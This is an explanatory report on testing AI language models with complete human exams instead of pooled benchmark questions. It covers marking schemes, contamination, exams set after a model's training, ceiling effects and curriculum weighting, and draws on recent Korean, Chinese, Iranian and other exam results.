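# Testing AI on Whole Human Exams and on Isolated Questions

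## What does a human exam have that a set of benchmark questions lacks?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers, used to score and compare AI models. Many benchmarks draw on exams for people, including school-leaving exams, university entrance tests, and licensing exams for doctors and lawyers. Their compilers usually take the questions but leave out the official marks, the balance of topics, the time limit, the examiners and the other candidates. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models on Vietnam's school-leaving exam, observes that almost all such benchmarks keep the questions and discard the marking scheme. Fewer researchers give models complete exam papers and keep at least some of the exam's rules. News reports on both kinds of study say that a model "passed" an exam, though the evidence for that claim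 differs a good deal.

### One question, used twice

Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, quote a science question for American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. What happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts? The pupil picks one of four options: the particles gain mass, contain less energy, move more rapidly or increase in volume. (They move more rapidly.)

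Suppose a researcher adds this question to a benchmark. It becomes an item, which is one question or one separately marked part of a question. A program sends the item to the model on its own, reads off the letter the model chose, and records a 1 if it is right or a 0 if it is wrong. The benchmark's result is accuracy, the number of items right divided by the total number of items. In a pool of 14,079 items, the size of one well-known test set, the question about the block of iron moves the result by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, as does every other item, hard or easy. An item-level benchmark like this is cheap to run, a computer can mark it, and anyone can repeat it.

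In an exam such as New York State's Grade 8 science test, time spent on the question about the block of iron would leave less for the other questions. According to NYSUT's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test*, an information sheet from the state's teachers' union, pupils have two hours for the written part and another hour for a practical part. The written paper in the New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2009) had 83 questions, so a pupil who wanted to finish had, on average, a little under a minute and a half for each.

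An exam question must also fit the blueprint, the exam board's plan of which topics and skills a paper must cover and in what proportion. The 2009 rating guide for teachers maps each question to the state curriculum, which gives an idea of the proportions. Nine questions cover the particles and properties of matter, for example, and four cover heredity. If a paper already has enough questions on particles, the board leaves out the question about the block of iron, however good it is. A pool has no such limit and can hold as many questions on melting as its compilers find.

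A human exam also has a marking scheme, the set of official rules that turn answers into marks, including weights, partial credit and penalties. Under the scoring key for the New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2016), a correct multiple-choice answer earns one credit, and a pupil who marks two options gets none. The rules for written answers are more complex. In 2009 one question required pupils to plot five points on a graph and join them. All five points and a correct line earned two credits; three or four points with a correct line earned one. The next question required a reading from the graph, and a pupil who had drawn the graph wrongly could still earn the credit if the reading matched it. That rule cannot work when each item is scored separately against a fixed key, because the right answer to one question depends on what the candidate wrote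 for the one before.

An examiner decides the cases that the scheme leaves open. A question related to the block-of-iron one, on the same 2009 paper, asked pupils to describe the relation between temperature and motion in their own words. The guide gives three sample answers, including "the higher the temperature, the faster the motion", and teachers must credit any other wording with the same general meaning. The guide is stricter on other questions. When pupils are asked how to reduce carbon dioxide in the air, "don't pollute" gets no marks because it is too vague. If a question calls for two examples and a pupil lists five, the teacher marks only the first two, which would matter for a language model that tends to list every possibility.

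A human exam's marks become a result with consequences. Teachers use a conversion chart to turn the raw marks for the written and practical parts into a final score. In the New York State Education Department's chart (2015), 67 on the written part and 33 on the practical part gave a final score of 80. The department forbade schools to reuse an earlier year's chart, presumably because two papers are never equally hard. A pupil with a final score below 65 had to receive extra teaching, so a single credit, such as one for a block of iron, could decide whether a pupil had to receive it.

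New York compares its pupils with fixed levels of achievement. Other exam authorities also publish how all the human candidates did on a paper. A researcher can use a published distribution of marks to work out how many of those candidates a given mark beats. The candidates all saw the paper for the first time on the day of the exam, but it may already be in a model's training data, since New York, like many authorities, posts its old papers on the web. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

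In educational testing, reliability is the consistency of a score, or how close a candidate would come to the same mark on another day, with another version of the paper or with another examiner. Much of New York's guide is meant to improve reliability, for example the advice to mark every pupil's answer to one question before going on to the next. A single exam paper is clearly less reliable than a large pool of benchmark questions in one respect, because its score depends more on which questions happen to come up. If a model answers a proportion *p* of all such questions correctly, the usual standard error of its score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets 80% right, this is about a third of a percentage point on 14,079 questions and about six points on the 45 multiple-choice questions of a Grade 8 paper.

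Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. The same score can be good evidence for "this model answers most multiple-choice questions on melting" and poor evidence for "this model knows eighth-grade science". A larger pool of such questions makes the score more precise but doesn't strengthen the case for the second interpretation. Supporting that interpretation requires showing that the questions cover the subject and that marks are given for the right things. A human exam has a blueprint, a marking scheme and examiners for this purpose.

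### Three degrees of fidelity

Studies that use human exams differ in how much of this apparatus they keep.

At the first degree of fidelity, researchers pool exam questions without the exam's rules. Every item counts the same and the result is accuracy.

At the second degree, the model answers all or nearly all of a paper, and the researchers score it using the official marks. They may also compare its total with human candidates' marks. But they send the questions one at a time, and the model starts afresh with each. It never has to choose between finishing one answer and starting another, and a mistake in question 3 cannot affect its answer to question 4.

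At the third degree, the model receives the full paper in one timed session, and examiners mark its written answers as they would a pupil's. Here, "whole-exam evaluation" means any study at the second or third degree.

Most published studies of "full exams" belong to the second degree. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, took 632 items from 21 official Vietnamese papers, marked the models' answers by the education ministry's rules and compared the models with the candidates who had sat the same papers, but they presented one item at a time. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to come closer to real exam conditions in *LiveK12Bench*. They object that earlier benchmarks check little besides the final answer, whereas human exams also grade the working, weight the questions differently and impose a time limit. In their most exam-like setting, the model gets images of whole, uncropped pages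 from Chinese high-school papers and has to find the question and its diagrams by itself, but each request still gives the number of a single question to solve.

Examples of the third degree are hard to find. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) probably comes nearest. It used the June 2024 papers of the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and mainly tested models released before the exam. The marking was close to that of a real exam, because 54 experienced gaokao examiners marked the written answers without being told in advance that a machine had produced them. But the models did not sit the exam as a student would. In most subjects the researchers sent each major question separately, and in Chinese, mathematics and English they left out the images.

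### Exams as AI tests up to 2023

The results in this part are out of date because current models have overtaken all of these systems. Nguyen and colleagues report that the best models now average above 9.6 marks out of 10 on Vietnam's exam papers. How each team treated the exam is still worth knowing, because later studies adopted most of their choices.

Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project in 2011. ("Todai" is the short Japanese name of the University of Tokyo, and the "robot" was only software.) The aim, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), was a high score on the national multiple-choice admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own written exam in 2021. Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's directors, already pointed out that what is hard for people differs from what is hard for computers, which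 is the main difficulty in interpreting such scores. His example was an elementary school word problem about how long a factory that builds three cars a day needs to build twelve. This was harder for the programs of the time than an integral.

The team entered its software for mock exams from commercial test-preparation companies, which many real applicants also sat, and so it could report where the software stood among them. Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, gave the results as "deviation values", the standard Japanese scale. With *x* for the candidate's mark, *m* for the mean mark and *s* for the standard deviation,

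deviation value = 50 + 10 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

In mathematics the software scored 80 out of 120, a deviation value of 76.2, and in physics it scored 62 out of 100, a deviation value of 59.0. The marks are similar as percentages, 67% and 62%, but the mathematics mark was 2.6 standard deviations above the average candidate's and the physics mark 0.9, a gap that accuracy alone would not show. The groups of candidates also differed, with 1,168 science applicants sitting the mathematics paper, a mock of the University of Tokyo's own exam, and 264,604 people sitting the general mock exam that included physics. The mathematics software worked without help once someone had typed in the text, whereas in physics people still helped to set up the simulations.

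Clark and colleagues cite a report that the project ended in 2016, partly because its makers could not get a machine to understand meaning broadly enough. Work continued under the project's name for a while. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* announces a result on the 2019 national test, with a deviation value of 64.1.

Clark and colleagues worked on Aristo, a science question-answering system that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence started in 2014. In 2016, the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. By 2019, Aristo scored 91.6% on New York's Grade 8 questions, and the paper's title describes this as a rise from an F to an A. But the team tested Aristo only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which made up roughly a quarter of the Grade 8 questions. A pupil who answered only those questions,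 as accurately as Aristo, would get about 23% of all the questions right.

The omissions were connected, because only 38 of the 482 written-answer questions in 13 years of Grade 8 papers had no diagram. A system that could not read pictures therefore lost nearly the whole written part as well. Clark and colleagues acknowledged these limits, calling their comparison with the state's "distinction" level loose and writing that full science clearly requires "substantially more". They also kept each Regents exam whole when they divided their data, so that no exam had questions in both the training set and the test set. Many later benchmarks did not take this precaution.

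Question pools grew along with language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark usually called MMLU. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. The 14,079-item test set mentioned above is part of this collection. The score is plain accuracy, and the largest version of GPT-3, then a leading model, got 43.9%. Since no group of candidates had ever sat MMLU as an exam, Hendrycks and colleagues had to estimate how human experts would score. They used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the source exam where they knew it (about 87% for the medical exam) and made an educated guess elsewhere. The resulting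 estimate, 89.8%, became a yardstick for expert performance.

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, took 8,062 questions from official admission and qualification exams, including the gaokao, the American SAT and law-school tests. They then removed every question that would have needed a human marker. They did this for consistency, which is a fair reason, since automatic marking gives every laboratory the same score for the same answers. But it also removed the essays and open answers, a large part of what several of these exams assess, from a benchmark whose stated purpose was to test models on human exams.

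Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, kept the written answers. Their benchmark, GAOKAO-Bench, has 2,811 gaokao questions from 2010 to 2022, and two teachers marked each answer to the 1,030 questions that required human marking. The team also calculated a total on the exam's 750-point scale. For each subject, they took the model's percentage scores on the machine-marked and teacher-marked questions, multiplied each by the marks that the real exam gives to that kind of question, and added up the subjects. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 447 points in the sciences and 485 in the humanities. This method lies between the first and second degrees of fidelity. The weights are official, but the totals reflect average performance across more than a decade of questions, not performance on a single paper that pupils sat.

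The best-known table of exam results is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It has GPT-4 at 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many US states, and near the 90th percentile of candidates, a placing that Martinez disputed the same year, according to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025). Further down are weak results, such as a 2 out of 5 in Advanced Placement English Literature, a course exam for American high-school students. OpenAI described the procedure as a simulation of the conditions and scoring of the real exams. The appendix has the details:

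- The papers were recent official ones or practice exams from commercial study books.
- For multiple-choice sections the model saw worked examples from a similar exam first, and then produced an explanation and a letter for each question separately.
- One or two contractors with experience of the exam in question graded the formal essays. For other written answers OpenAI followed the official marking guidelines.
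- The model answered the multiple-choice and written sections in two different versions, a week apart in development.
- OpenAI combined the section scores with what it called the "best available approximations" of the official methods.

Some of those approximations add very little information beyond accuracy. For two sections of the GRE, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so GPT-4's 163 out of 170 in the quantitative section is just a rescaled accuracy of about 82%. In other exams, where essays made up much of the total, the official structure did change what the score meant. OpenAI also checked for contamination, rescored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores. The table therefore belongs at the second degree of fidelity, and it kept much more of the human exam than the question pools of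 the time did. It also made "percentile of human test-takers" a familiar way to describe a model, before anyone had settled what the phrase means when the test-taker is a machine.

### The questions that an exam raises

Each feature that the pools dropped leads to a question on which researchers can collect evidence:

- **A new paper.** Exam boards write fresh questions for every session. Do models score as well on papers that appeared after their training as on older ones?
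- **A blueprint.** Does a model's result change when the test has to cover the whole syllabus in the official proportions, diagrams and practical skills included?
- **A marking scheme.** How far do official weights, partial credit and penalties move a model's result away from its accuracy, and do they change which model comes out ahead?
- **Examiners.** How often does a model reach the right answer by working that an examiner would not credit? Do examiners agree with each other about a machine's essays?
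- **A time limit and a long paper.** Does a model lose marks when it has a limited budget of text to generate, or when it gets all the questions at once?
- **A cohort.** What share of human candidates does a model's mark beat, and do the same questions separate strong from weak among models as among people?
- **A use.** Universities and licensing bodies rely on exam marks because they expect them to say something about later study or work. Does a model's mark predict how well it does on tasks outside the exam?

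## How do current models score on newly set exam papers?

The best models of late 2026 get full or nearly full marks on national exam papers written after the models were trained, at least where a fixed answer key decides the marks. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and one independent developer, who tested models within hours or days of an exam. Academic researchers control test conditions better, but they often use exam papers that have been public for months, and newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested by the time they publish.

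### Why a new paper is a strong check

An exam board writes its paper in secret and releases it on a known date. If a model's training data ends before that date (its training cutoff is earlier than the exam), the model cannot have memorised the questions. Researchers can establish this without searching the training data, which companies rarely publish. Programming researchers use the same method. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how Jain and colleagues built a benchmark from contest problems with known publication dates. Some models, including GPT-4o, scored much lower on problems published after the model's release or cutoff.

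A pool of questions that has been online for years offers no such protection. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a controlled test on one such pool, MMLU, in which rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Clumsy rewording might explain part of the drop, but memory of the original wording probably explains some of it too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, worsened sharply within a month and now reaches base models, which companies later tune into assistants.

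It is less clear how much contamination adds to a score on a real exam. Wang and colleagues took 358 questions from Chinese school papers of June 2025, with the same mix of subjects and images as their main set from March 2026. All five models scored higher on the older papers, by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 7.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Wang and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment on contamination, but the March papers may have been harder. That would also lower every model's score, and could well lower the weakest model's most.

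*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), another controlled study, found no such gap across successive editions of Poland's licensing exams for doctors and dentists. Several models did about as well on the 2025 papers as on those of 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 results did not stand out either. But an easier recent paper could have hidden an effect. Researchers would need human candidates' marks on both the old and the new papers to correct for differences in difficulty.

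A new paper also protects only for a time, since the next generation of models may train on it. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which covers two sets of Greek exams, withholds its 2026 questions for this reason, but only the researchers' cleaned-up version stays private because the original exam files are public. Testing quickly is safer. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *2026 대학수학능력시험 수학 영역에서의 대규모 언어 모델 평가*, digitised South Korea's November 2025 mathematics paper within two hours of its release, and only one of the 24 models they tested got full marks.

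### What a new paper does not rule out

A model that can search the web can look up the answer key during the test, whatever its training cutoff. Exam authorities often publish the key on the day of the exam, and teachers and tutoring companies post worked solutions soon after. A new paper therefore works as a check only if the tester turns search off or at least records what the model looked up.

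Near-copies are harder to deal with. Examiners return to the same topics every year, and a "new" question may be an old one with different numbers or a different story. Developers can filter out training passages that overlap with a test, but *Large Language Models* points out that such filters cannot exclude paraphrased questions.

Models could also have trained on decades of past papers, with solutions. Human candidates practise on past papers too, so this isn't cheating, but no pupil has read all of them. Full marks on this year's paper therefore show only that a model can answer new questions in a very familiar format, and it may do worse on kinds of questions that no exam board has ever set.

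A small press test shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart once an exam paper is old. *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* (장, 2026), an article in the Herald Business newspaper, describes giving an AI four Korean-language questions from the November 2025 entrance exam without the literary text they were about. The AI got all four right. With five options per question, blind guessing would do this about once in 625 attempts, so luck is unlikely. The AI may have remembered the exam, which had been public for a year, known the literary work from elsewhere, or inferred the answers from the wording of the options. If the exam had been released that morning, the AI could not have remembered it, but the other two explanations would still be possible.

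### A controlled study with search left on

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, were careful about most things. They took the 440 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 exams in electrical and computer engineering, removed seven ambiguous ones, and gave the remaining 433 to four models in both Persian and English. Each question went into a new conversation. GPT-5 got 79.9% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4%, Grok 4 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.3%. The gap of roughly seven to nine points between the upper pair and the lower pair was too large to put down to chance. (Newer models have since replaced all four.)

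But they ran the test in October 2025, when both years' papers and answer keys were already public. They also used the models through Perplexity, a search-based AI service, with web retrieval left on. A correct answer could come from engineering knowledge, memory of the exam or a web page containing the key. The models missed at least a fifth of the questions, so they did not copy the key every time, but the recorded answers don't show how often they did. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad accept this and advise readers to treat the scores as upper bounds on what the models could do without outside help.

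The study looked for signs of leakage by comparing the two years. The odds of a correct answer on the 2025 papers were 0.94 times the odds on the 2024 papers (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.30), so there was no detectable difference. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence against leakage, because both years' papers were online and leakage from both would produce the same equal scores as no leakage. The ranking of the models is also less certain than the statistics suggest, because one model may use search results better than another.

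### The Korean entrance exam of November 2026

South Korea held its national university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), on 19 November 2026. Journalists gave it to AI systems that day and the next, so the papers were new, but the testing conditions were loosely controlled.

Jung (2026) gave three AI services the English and mathematics papers as PDF files and checked their answers against the official key (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Korea Times). The test left out English listening and included all three mathematics electives, of which a real candidate takes only one.

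| Service | English reading (28 questions) | Mathematics (46 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 |

In mathematics, the free ChatGPT got only two answers wrong. Its score was low mainly because it marked another 12 as unconfirmed, and it was right on 32 of the 34 questions it answered. Perplexity made one mistake, on a geometry question about a hexagonal prism, and left two questions blank because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph in the PDFs. The test therefore partly measured how well each service handled the files. Claude reported that the formulas came through as garbled text, so it turned the pages into images and worked from those. It also used Python to check its answers to two probability and statistics questions by listing every case, which candidates in an exam hall cannot do.

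Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking, because settings and tool use differed between the services and the times were approximate. Jung also doesn't report whether the services could search the web, and the official key was already public. The 74 out of 74 is good evidence that a paid service with its usual tools can produce a perfect set of answers to these papers, but weaker evidence of how well the model would score unaided.

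김 (2026), in *"수능 풀어서 정답 알려줘" 챗GPT 시키자…3분 만에 국·영·수 풀어 '만점'*, reports a test by the news agency Newsis on the day of the exam. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen both got full marks in Korean, mathematics and English reading without searching the web. Astra took two minutes and 44 seconds for all three papers and ran code for some calculations. Gemini sometimes asked the tester to recheck a question because it could not read a graph or formula properly. When someone repeated the experiment with a paid version of ChatGPT, some answers were reportedly wrong.

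In *"아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니*, 김 (2026) of the news site ZDNet Korea gave the Korean-language paper to two OpenAI models offered in the ChatGPT service, Astra and the cheaper, faster Luna. Astra scored 100, while Luna scored 88 with one elective and 83 with the other. Both answered all 17 non-fiction reading questions correctly. Luna lost marks on a classical novel and on grammar, among other things. One question it missed was about which suggestions a group of students had used in their presentation. Luna explained that the presentation showed no tourist route, but then chose the option stating that it did.

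Settings can affect a score as much as the choice of model. In the same article, Luna scores 18.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, with medium reasoning and 59.3% with maximum reasoning. Many press reports name only the service, so they leave out most of what a reader would need to repeat the test.

The broadest test of the new CSAT came from Gu Yugyeom, a developer at Soonchunhyang University who also publishes such results for earlier papers. It is unofficial, but closer to a controlled study than the newspapers' own tests. Gu connected to each model directly, gave it no search tool or calculator, and supplied the questions as text with the pictures attached. The models took every elective in Korean and mathematics, English, Korean history, and 17 "inquiry" subjects in the sciences and social studies. Gu then averaged the electives to get a total out of 450. 이 (2026), in *AI로 수능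 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, lists these totals:

| Model | Developer | Total out of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 450 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 450 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 449.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 449.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 449.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 449.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 438 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 434.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 432.7 |
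| K-EXAONE 2.5 | LG AI Research | 414.7 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | 392.8 |
| Raon-1 Mini Preview | Krafton | 357.2 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT | 352.8 |

The totals are hard to compare exactly because reasoning settings varied and not every model could take images. A low total may partly reflect pictures the model could not see. The totals also don't show how unevenly some models scored across subjects. LG's model got 100 in mathematics, 98 in Korean and 96 in English, but only 70.7 out of 100 in the inquiry subjects. A test of just the three main subjects, like the one Newsis ran, would have placed it almost level with the leaders.

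### The gaokao of June 2026

Every mark in the Korean results comes from an answer key. China's gaokao also has essays and long written solutions, which people have to mark. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), a newspaper in Guangdong province, organised a test on the gaokao for *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). It gave eight Chinese and American models the papers in all subjects, with the same prompt for each and only one attempt. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers independently, without knowing which model had written them.

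In the physics track, which covers Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology, Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first with 708 out of 750. According to the newspaper, that score is among those of Guangdong's top candidates, whose exact results the province does not publish. In the history track, only Spark X2 scored above 700.

The models differed little on questions with fixed answers, and lost more marks in writing and on the last, hardest mathematics problems. The teachers deducted marks for faults that any strict marker would penalise. The best essay, by Qwen 3.7 Max, scored 57 out of 60, losing one mark for running to 1,228 characters and two for an average theme and a weak ending. The worst, by GLM-5.2, scored 53, partly because its examples were stale. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on the final mathematics problem for using university-level notation.

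As evidence, the test has serious flaws:

- The newspaper did not have the official papers. It pieced the questions together from several versions that were circulating online, and concedes that they may not match the originals exactly.
- It could not get Guangdong's geography paper in time and used Shandong province's instead. This affects the history-track totals but not the 708.
- It used the models' public web versions and does not mention switching off web search, although the questions were evidently online by then.
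- Each model had one attempt, so a gap of a few marks between two of them may be chance.

A second press test that month gave an even higher mark in one subject. 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports that Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. The article centres on that product, so it deserves less weight. A week later, the mathematics educator Wu Kang told the Yangcheng Evening News that AI would need about another year to get full marks in gaokao mathematics. Whether a model has already done so may depend on how strictly the marker treats notation from outside the syllabus.

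### The ceiling effect

A test has a ceiling effect when it is so easy for the people or systems taking it that their scores bunch together at the maximum and no longer reflect the differences between them. The top of Gu's table clearly shows this. The inquiry score is twice the average over 17 subjects, so one wrong answer to a three-point question in one subject lowers the total by 2 × 3/17, or about 0.35 points. A model that makes only one such mistake in the whole exam scores 449.6. First and sixth place are 0.7 points apart, a difference of about two questions out of several hundred.

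Differences that small may disappear if the models take the exam again, as the repeated ChatGPT test suggests. The Iranian study has firmer evidence that single answers are unstable. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad gave models the same questions in Persian and in English, and the models got one version right and the other wrong for 14% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model. The mismatches went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was almost the same in both languages. Those were older models on harder questions, and current ones are presumably more consistent on the CSAT, but even slight inconsistency could reorder six models that are two questions apart.

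A perfect score also gives only a rough idea of how often a model makes mistakes, even though the usual standard error for such a score is zero. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* questions right with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 74, this is about 0.05. Claude's 74 out of 74 is therefore just about compatible with one mistake in every 25 questions of this kind, and fully compatible with one in a thousand. The exam is too short to distinguish between these two error rates, and the difference matters to anyone planning to rely on the model.

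All the models can answer many of the same questions correctly even when none has a total score near 100%. In the Iranian study, no model scored much above 80%, but all four answered 209 of the 433 questions correctly in both languages, and none answered another 28 correctly in either. Neither group helps to rank the models, so only the remaining 196 questions, fewer than half, can separate them. Adding more questions that every model answers correctly would lengthen the test without making it better at telling the models apart.

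The CSAT is too easy to rank the top six models, but it spreads the other seven over 85 points, and its Korean paper clearly separated Luna from Astra. The Vietnamese papers that Nguyen and colleagues used also leave the best models little room to score higher. Harder exams may not separate the top models for long: 장 (2026), in *‘국어 지문도 안 봤는데 다 맞혔다’…수능 문제 쉽게 푸는 AI*, mentions that three AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

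Human candidates also get full marks, but rarely. 박 (2026), in *"알려지면 괜한 의심 받을라"…수능 가채점 만점자들 신원 공개 꺼려*, reports that at least three did so on the November 2026 CSAT, according to provisional marking done before the official results, due on 11 December. A few perfect scores don't make the exam less useful, because its purpose is to spread out all the other candidates. The exam authority could set questions hard enough to separate Astra from Neon, but hardly any pupils could answer them.

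## What does covering a whole curriculum add?

A test that covers a whole curriculum can show where a model is weak, which a single average often hides. It also lets researchers apply the exam's own rule for passing. However, the scores are less precise, because a balanced exam has to be short. Many studies also lose part of the benefit by leaving out essays, diagrams or practical work.

### Planned samples and available questions

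Content validity is how well a test's questions represent the subject it is supposed to measure. No exam can ask about everything in a syllabus, so an exam board samples from it according to a blueprint. If heredity took up a fifth of a biology course, an exam with no question on heredity would have poor content validity, even if every question was excellent.

Compilers of benchmarks often start from the questions they can find rather than from a curriculum. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38.2% of them used human exams or other existing sources. It also found that 12.3% took all their tasks from data that were easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. In a benchmark built like this, a topic's weight depends largely on how many questions about it were available.

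MMLU is an example. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that it has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a plain average favours the better lawyer. Invented scores for two models show how far this can go:

| | Law (1,763 questions) | Chemistry (303 questions) | Average over all 2,066 questions | Average of the two subjects |
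|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 95% | 82.2% | 87.5% |

Model A is 10 points better at law and 35 points worse at chemistry, but it still has the higher plain average. One extra point in law makes up for almost six lost points in chemistry, although nobody decided to weight the subjects that way.

Averaging the subjects equally removes this accident but introduces another, because a subject that the compilers split in two would count twice. An exam board's weights are less arbitrary, since they follow what schools are meant to teach. But those weights are designed for pupils, and someone choosing a model for a chemistry laboratory would do better to look at the chemistry score alone.

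Accidental weights change the scores on Pan-Ex, one of the Greek benchmarks in *Pass or Fail?*, but not the order of the four models tested. Pan-Ex pools questions from ten subjects of Greece's university entrance exams. Its average for open-ended questions includes 149 items in Latin and only 42 in modern Greek, so Latin counts three and a half times as much. Giving all ten subjects equal weight would raise KriKri-8B, a small model adapted to Greek, from 59.3% to 61.9%, and the larger Qwen3-32B from 75.5% to 76.3%. Accidental weights can reverse a ranking when two models have opposite strengths, as in the invented example, but they have little effect when one model is better at nearly everything.

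### The cost of a short paper

An exam's planned sample has few questions, so its score is less precise. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, the standard error introduced earlier, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is about 4.4 percentage points on the Korean exam's 46 mathematics questions, compared with 0.25 on MMLU's test set. Halving the error would take four times as many questions, which human candidates would not have time to answer.

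The formula assumes that the items are independent, so a wrong answer to one doesn't make a wrong answer to another more likely. Exam papers often break this assumption. A reading paper may ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage can miss all five. If items come in groups of *m* with a correlation of *r* between answers within a group, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five questions to a passage and a correlation of 0.2, the 4.4 points become 5.9. Question pools can contain such groups too, so their standard errors may also be too small.

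A blueprint works slightly in the other direction. Since it fixes the number of questions on each topic, a model cannot get lucky with a paper full of its best topics. With *w*ₖ for the weight of topic *k*, *n*ₖ for the number of questions on it and *p*ₖ for the model's chance of answering one correctly, the standard error is

√( Σ *w*ₖ² *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / *n*ₖ ).

Suppose a model always answers correctly in half the topics and 80% of the time in the other half. On a paper with 23 questions from each half, its score has a standard error of 4.2 points, only slightly less than the 4.4 points it would have if the 46 questions were drawn at random from all the topics. Planning which topics a paper covers makes it representative, but making the score much more precise requires more questions.

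### Compensation and separate minimums

A curriculum with several subjects needs a rule for combining the results. Under compensation, strength in one subject offsets weakness in another, and the candidate passes if the weighted total is high enough. The alternative is to require a minimum score in each subject.

In the Korean totals in the previous section, high marks in one subject can make up for low marks in another. LG's model got 92% of the marks despite scoring 70.7 in the sciences and social studies. It would not have met a university admission requirement of 80 in every subject.

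Letting high marks in one subject offset low marks in another makes sense when the total is meant to rank applicants by general attainment. It makes less sense for a licence to practise, because a doctor's knowledge of skin diseases doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong dose of insulin. But each separate minimum is another point at which a good candidate can fail by bad luck, whereas good and bad luck partly cancel out in a total. Someone with a 95% chance of meeting each of eight minimums has only a 66% chance of meeting all eight, if the results are independent.

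Exam boards mostly handle compensation by adding up the marks and looking up the grade. But people also have to decide which totals deserve which grade, and they do this partly by reading candidates' work. Baird and Scharaschkin (2002), researchers at the English exam board AQA, studied whether the amount of work examiners see affects their judgement. *Is the whole worth more than the sum of the parts?* reports two experiments with A-levels, the subject exams that English pupils take at about 18. Examiners judged which grade the work deserved, sometimes from a single question paper and sometimes from everything a candidate had written in the subject.

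In both experiments, examiners who judged whole performances seemed to let a candidate's strengths on one paper partly make up for weaknesses on another. They didn't do this when they judged papers one at a time. Baird and Scharaschkin suspected that examiners might expect more for a given grade when they see only part of a candidate's work, and predicted more of this "tunnel vision" as A-levels moved to smaller units.

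An earlier experiment, reported in *The effects of consistency of performance on A-level examiners' judgements of standards* (Scharaschkin and Baird, 2000), found that unevenness within a single paper also affects examiners' judgements, after allowing for the total mark. In biology, examiners judged candidates lower when their answers varied a lot in quality. In sociology, they preferred very consistent candidates to those of average consistency. The marking scheme gave no marks for consistency in either subject.

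These experiments are old and concern pupils, but they are relevant to how people describe AI results. Researchers usually mark a model's answers separately, add up the marks and report the grade that a pupil with the same total would get. An examiner who read all of the model's work together might choose a different grade. The two grades would be most likely to differ when the work is uneven, with perfect answers next to elementary mistakes.

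### Official pass marks in Japanese healthcare exams

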